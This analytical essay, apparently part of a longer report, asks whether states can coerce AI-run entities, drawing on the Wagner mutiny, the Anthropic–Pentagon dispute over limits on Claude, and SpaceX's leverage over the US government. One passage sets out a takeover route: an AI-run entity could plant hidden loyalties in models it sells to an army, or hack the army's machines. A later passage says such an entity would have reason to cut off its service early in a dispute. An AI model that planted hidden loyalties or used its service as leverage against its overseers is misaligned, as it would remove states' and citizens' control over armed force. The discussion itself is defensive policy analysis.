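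The law in most rich countries makes that sale difficult. An American law of 2018 forbids anyone to fly a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without permission from the aviation regulator. Breaking it brings a fine of at most $25,000, but possessing an unregistered bomb or grenade can bring up to ten years in prison. In Britain the Firearms Act 1968 bans private possession of machine guns and exploding ammunition without a minister's authority. An AI-run entity can't go to prison, so these laws would work mainly by deterring its suppliers and any people it hired. They would not stop a company that made weapons under a government licence, so a licensed AI-run arms maker could legally keep a warehouse full of armed drones.

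International law adds little for now. No treaty specifically covers weapons that pick their own targets, although governments have been discussing them in Geneva for 12 years. The 128 countries in the main UN convention on inhumane weapons were due to decide in November 2026 whether to start negotiating such a treaty. The talks are mostly about how these weapons may be used rather than who may own them.

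The autonomous drones sent to Zaporizhzhia still needed people to build them, fit the explosives, load the maps and launch them. Larger aircraft need far more staff. The US Air Force estimated in 2011 that it took about 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock. No robot can yet replace a ground crew, but robots may eventually do this work. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once factories make them in large numbers.

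For now, a private drone force would still need employees, who could refuse to load the explosives or could call the police. But it would need far fewer employees than the Company needed soldiers, and they would not have to be brave. Their work might also be hard to notice. Ukraine makes millions of drones a year, many of them in small workshops, so building several thousand would not require a conspicuous factory.

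A country can own a weapon without controlling its software. Countries that have bought the American F-35 fighter, for example, depend on the United States for its updates. An AI developer can keep similar control over a model by running it only in its own data centres. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that OpenAI promised to do this in its early 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, made hours after the Pentagon had moved against Anthropic for refusing it unrestricted access. OpenAI reasoned that a weapon needs a model on board to make its own decisions in battle, so a model that stays in a data centre can't control an autonomous drone.

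The promise restricts OpenAI's models, but it would not stop armies or others from using other software. The computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones had everything they needed to operate on board. They were not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the code that determined what to attack. Since the drones had no radio link, neither Nvidia nor the Russian operators could have called them back. A supplier could refuse to update such a drone, but the drone would keep working with its old software.

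### The Wagner mutiny

The Wagner Group is the closest recent parallel to the Company's army. The businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin founded this Russian private military company in 2014, and it fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Mercenary groups are officially illegal in Russia, as RFE/RL's *Putin Signs Decree Obliging Paramilitary Fighters To Swear Oath To Russian Flag* notes, but the ban had little effect while the government found Wagner useful.

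Wagner depended on the state even more than the Company did. RUSI's *Wagner’s March on Moscow Left Unresolved Challenges in its Wake* reports that most of Wagner's money and equipment came from Russian military intelligence, and that the justice ministry let it recruit in prisons. Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget* reports that President Vladimir Putin said after the mutiny that the state had fully funded Wagner, including 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) in pay and bonuses in one year. Putin had an obvious motive to say this, and RUSI mentions that Wagner also earned money from concessions in Africa.

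In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered Wagner and similar groups to sign contracts that would put them under its command. Prigozhin refused. On 23 June he announced a march against the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and within hours his men had occupied the headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don from which the army was running the war in Ukraine. An armoured column then drove most of the way to Moscow. The air force bombed it, and Wagner shot down several aircraft, killing at least 13 servicemen, but ground troops hardly resisted.

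*Who Was Prigozhin Counting On to Back His Failed Mutiny?* (Komin, 2023) attributes this to divisions among the officers. Many had risen under Shoigu's predecessor, owed Shoigu nothing, and sympathised with Prigozhin's complaints. They neither joined Prigozhin nor stopped him. Their discretion thus let a private army drive hundreds of kilometres through Russia, although human discretion is supposed to restrain such armies.

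Prigozhin turned back after about a day. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, had brokered a deal that spared Prigozhin punishment, and Fortune (2023) credits Lukashenko's intervention with ending the mutiny. But Prigozhin also had good reasons to accept. Komin writes that he had hoped for support from powerful people in Moscow, but none openly backed him. According to The Loop's *The downfall of Prigozhin*, only a minority of Wagner's roughly 20,000 fighters had followed him, no entire army unit had changed sides, and elite troops were waiting in the capital. RUSI adds that Putin had conceded nothing, so Prigozhin faced a battle in which neither side could predict whom its own men would obey.

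Supplies would soon have become a problem. Sergey Migdal, who has worked in the police and intelligence, told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) that Wagner relied entirely on the defence ministry for ammunition. Prigozhin therefore had to win quickly, but this dependence can hardly explain why he stopped after a single day, since his men had brought enough ammunition to shoot down aircraft.

The state then broke up Wagner's force in Ukraine. Putin said that Wagner would close there and offered its fighters contracts with the defence ministry (Vatican News, 2023). Those who preferred to stay with Prigozhin could go to Belarus. Two months after the mutiny, Prigozhin died in a plane crash, and the Kremlin denied ordering his death. Two days after the crash, Putin ordered all members of groups like Wagner to swear loyalty to Russia and strict obedience to their commanders (The Moscow Times, 2023).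 Parliament had done something similar in 1858 when it transferred the Company's soldiers to the Queen, though it did not ask them to take a new oath.

Putin's measures worked less well outside Ukraine. *After Prigozhin* (Giustozzi and Lewis, 2024) finds that Russia had trouble replacing Wagner in Africa and Syria without losing what had made it useful. *Russia after the Wagner mutiny* (Lassila and Zavadskaya, 2023) argues that the underlying weakness remained, because Putin's system still relied on unofficial groups to do what official ones did badly.

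If Wagner had been a force of machines, Prigozhin could have sent all of it to Moscow, with no fighters staying behind. But Russian machines guarding the road would not have sympathised with his complaints, and they might have stopped him outside Rostov. His machines would have run short of the ministry's ammunition just as his men would have. Automation would have removed the soldiers' doubts on both sides, and the Russian state would have gained more from this because it had more weapons and supplies.

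### Owning the machines and controlling the software

That result assumes that each side controls its own machines. The table compares a state's power over an AI-run entity with what it would be if all soldiers were human. Its cases differ in which side owns a large automated force and which side controls the force's software.

| Owner of the force | Controller of its software | Effect on the state's power over the entity |
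|---|---|---|
| State | State | Stronger, because the force won't refuse to act |
| State | Entity | Much weaker, because the force might stand still or change sides |
| Entity | State | Stronger, until the entity replaces the software |
| Entity | Entity | Weaker, if the entity also has its own supplies |

In late 2026 the large armed forces belong to states, and people still operate nearly all of their weapons. If states keep these forces and control the software, automation will favour states. A government in the Crown's position in 1859 would not have to wonder whether its forces would obey an order to fire. Kulveit and colleagues give a good reason to dislike this outcome, since the government could also count on those forces to fire on its own citizens.

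An AI-run entity with its own force would be dangerous, but it would have to build that force where a stronger state could see it. Taking control of software that the state's army already used would be much easier. The entity might do this as a supplier, by hiding a loyalty to itself in the models it sold, or it might hack the army's machines later. Davidson and colleagues say that current methods of training hidden loyalties into a model are crude and easy to detect, but they expect this to change as AI takes over AI development.

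One recommendation is that armies buy their AI systems from several independent suppliers. Britain had similar protection in 1857, when the Bengal army mutinied but the separate armies of Madras and Bombay mostly did not. An army whose drones all ran on one company's software would lack that protection, even if it owned every drone.

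## When a state depends on the entity it could coerce

A government that could seize an AI-run entity's machines and money might still leave the entity alone to avoid losing whatever it supplied. Britain could end Company rule in 1858 because the same officials and soldiers could carry on under the Crown. Seventy years earlier, ministers who wanted to take over the Company's army depended on it to hold India.

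### How dependence protects a supplier

Suppose a service is worth $100 million a month more to a government than the best available alternative, and a proper replacement would take a year to find. If the supplier answers a threat by stopping work, the government loses $1.2 billion, whatever the size of its army. Carrying out the threat to win a concession worth $500 million would be foolish, and a supplier that knows this can ignore the threat. If a second supplier could take over within a month, the loss would fall to $100 million and the threat would be believable. In the bargaining model described earlier, dependence raises the state's cost of fighting.

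The supplier also loses income during the quarrel, so much depends on which side can hold out longer. It also matters whether the supplier delivers a product or runs a service. A government with its own copy of an AI model can keep using it after a quarrel, but a satellite company can cut off a customer remotely.

### Two limits on the use of Claude

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, is the best recent test of what a state can do to an AI developer it relies on. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.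 By February 2026 Claude was the only AI model running in the military's classified systems, according to Mint's *Pentagon taps Boeing, Lockheed Martin in first step to blacklist Anthropic*.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic that it must allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

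The department mainly argued that the military should decide how to fight, within the law, without a company's permission. Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* quotes an official who objected to a vendor that would "insert itself into the chain of command". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officers would have to call the company for approval each time they wanted an exception. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports that he also objected to a supplier whose policy preferences were "baked into the model".

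Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. He also offered several times to help the department switch suppliers.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Amodei three days to accept the department's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first, to obtain Claude without the two limits.

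Lin later found these threats inconsistent, because invoking the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while applying the label implied that it was a danger. They are inconsistent if the danger is secret sabotage, but a government can also reasonably worry that a supplier it can't easily replace will openly refuse it. An unnamed official quoted by Mint admitted that removing Claude would be very painful, and promised to "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand".

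### The orders of February and March

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to defence.

Both men made an exception for the military, which could keep using Claude for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time. The government was calling the company a threat to national security while insisting that it keep supplying the armed forces. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed.

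On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. A day later Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. Seventeen days later Lin suspended the presidential order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations. The company had to challenge the other designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused to suspend it in April. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's supply of AI during a war.

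### Why the two courts disagreed

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also struck down the designation before her. The statute behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no reason to think Anthropic would do so.

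The department first claimed that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the department did not dispute, that it has no access to a model once the department has installed it. The department then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin replied that the department tests each new version and decides when to install it.

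On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. The second statute covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives were irrelevant. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage".

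Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying she thought Congress had meant the law to cover hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being named a national security threat. The National Law Review adds that the majority's reading could apply to any software company able to send an update or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

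Both courts could be right about the statutes, because the statutes are worded differently, but they also disagreed about the facts. Lin found that the government acted because of what Anthropic said in public, while Katsas found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin's explanation better fits the ban on all dealings with contractors, which did far more than remove Claude from military systems. Katsas's explanation fits the removal at least as well as Lin's does, because Hegseth had demanded the contract term before Amodei publicly refused it.

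Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation was still in force at the start of December.

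### What the government could do

The table separates the government's ordinary power to choose its suppliers from its attempts to compel or punish one.

| Measure | Kind of power | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving military work to other AI developers | Procurement | Lawful, as both sides accepted |
| Making Anthropic supply Claude without limits | Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | Threatened but never tried |
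| Excluding Anthropic under the "adversary" statute | Law | Struck down in August |
| Excluding Anthropic under the "any person" statute | Law | Upheld in September, with a request for rehearing pending |
| Barring contractors from all business with Anthropic | None; the department conceded that no statute allowed it | Struck down in August |
| Ordering all federal agencies to stop using Claude | Presidential order | Ruled unlawful retaliation in August |

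The department managed to switch suppliers through procurement, but slowly. Its chief information officer had given it 180 days from 5 March to remove Claude. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, just after the deadline, about 90% of its classified AI work had been moved off Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The department could withstand the dispute because rivals could do much the same work and because Anthropic did not try to cut off the service in the meantime.

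Anthropic kept both limits, so the government did not get what it had originally demanded. The company could afford to lose the Pentagon's business. It had estimated that the full set of measures would cost billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but in November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The court orders in California had protected it from the widest measures, so its success doesn't show that it could have withstood all of them.

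The replacement may not have given the department the freedom it wanted. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The wording could matter, because a limit that merely repeats existing law adds no new restriction. If OpenAI's limits go further than the law, the department has exchanged one supplier with conditions for another.

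The case only partly tests coercive superiority. Anthropic broke no law by refusing a contract term, so the state had no order to enforce and did not send police to its offices. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have been a closer test. Hegseth may have held back because he expected to lose in court, because he had other suppliers, or because a company forced to retrain a model might do it badly.

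### Mythos and the rest of the government

While the department was removing Claude, other parts of the government wanted Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding flaws in software. Lin's ruling cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun to use it. On 17 April, six weeks after the formal designations, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June agencies were still asking for access while the White House gave them no guidance.

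Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". Less than two weeks later, Anthropic released a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to approved cyber security teams across the American public sector through a government cloud service. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants in an earlier trial had found at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months. The participants counted these themselves, and Anthropic did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed.

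Lin treated the talks about Mythos as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. The talks also suggest, but do not prove, that the government depended on Anthropic, since a government may want a tool it could manage without. The department had found substitutes for Claude in its classified work, but officials seem to have thought Anthropic's model was worth having for finding software flaws, despite the quarrel. A government can therefore stop relying on a supplier in one area while coming to rely on it in another.

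### Musk's satellites and spacecraft

Elon Musk's company SpaceX has been harder to replace. Ukraine's army came to rely on its Starlink service soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. Dalrymple's example, Musk's refusal to provide coverage near Crimea, is well supported. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched Starlink off during a Ukrainian drone attack, but later corrected this, saying the service had not been working there. Musk confirmed that he had refused an urgent request to turn it on, and said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war.

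Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered a shutdown of working service in parts of southern Ukraine, including around Kherson, in late September 2022. It cited three people familiar with the order and said that Ukrainian soldiers lost communications during an advance. The evidence for this shutdown is weaker than for the refusal near Crimea, because the sources are unnamed and SpaceX called the report inaccurate. But SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly in 2023 that the company had limited Ukraine's ability to control drones through Starlink.

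Ukraine could not coerce SpaceX because the company's offices, owner and satellites were all out of its reach. SpaceX was based in the United States, but the US government chose to pay the company rather than coerce it. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. The contract gave the US government some say over the service and avoided a conflict with a company that also launched many government satellites.

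The American government's dependence became obvious on 5 June 2025, when Trump and Musk fell out over a tax and spending bill. Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money was to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft immediately. Dragon was then the only American craft in regular service that could take astronauts to the International Space Station, and NASA's main alternative was to ask Russia for seats. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, urged Trump to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act.

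Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and Trump did not carry out his. That July, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they could not cancel most of them, because the Pentagon and NASA needed the work. SpaceX also needed the government, since it held contracts worth billions of dollars and could not launch without official licences. Musk gave way first, perhaps because he had more to lose or because he regretted an angry post. The review is better evidence of the government's dependence than either man's threats, because officials had looked for services they could do without.

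### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

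The accord is poor evidence that the government lacked the power to make companies restrain themselves and so had to ask them. Trump had not tried and failed to impose binding rules, and he said he would never "stifle" AI. OpenAI, which signed the accord, had already said it backed federal testing of advanced models, so at least some binding rules would have met less resistance than Hegseth's demands did.

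The accord therefore looks mainly like a choice, though dependence may have influenced it. A president who wants AI for economic growth and competition with China has good reason not to risk slowing the companies that build it. The Company benefited from similar caution while its trade brought in revenue. Government weakness would be a better explanation if officials had drafted binding rules and dropped them for fear of what the companies would do.

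### A supplier with no executives

An AI-run entity in Anthropic's position would have no chief executive for a minister to summon or threaten with prison. It might respond only to the loss of its contracts, money or machines. It might also be worse at compromise. Amodei could give up most of his company's restrictions in negotiations, but if an entity's founder had written its terms into its software and then left, there might be nobody with the authority to change them.

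The government could still pressure the people the entity deals with. After the February orders, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work on a federal contract. An AI-run entity's customers, landlords and bankers would be just as vulnerable. But if the government was the largest customer, it would itself suffer when the others left and the service failed.

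Taking over the business would be harder than it was in 1858. An AI developer's employees could work for new managers, as the Company's officials did, but at an AI-run entity perhaps only the software could run the service. If the state seized the computers, the software might not work for it, or might work badly in ways that no official could detect. The state would be in a better position if it already had a tested copy on its own machines, as the Department of War had with Claude.

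An AI-run entity's rights in court are uncertain. A company of the kind Bayern describes could sue in its own name, at least until someone challenged its right to exist. Uncontrolled agents without a legal entity could not sue. Lin's ruling relied on an American company's constitutional rights to free speech and a fair hearing, and judges might be reluctant to extend these rights to a firm with no human owners or managers. The appeals court's reading of the second statute, if it survives a rehearing, would also help the government, because officials would not have to prove what the software intended.

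Giving an AI-run entity fewer rights would make it legally easier to coerce but could make coercing it more dangerous. Anthropic did not need to withdraw its service to defend itself, because it could go to court and win at least part of its case. An entity without access to the courts would have little to bargain with except the service it supplied, so it would have reason to cut off that service early in a dispute, before the government could find a replacement.
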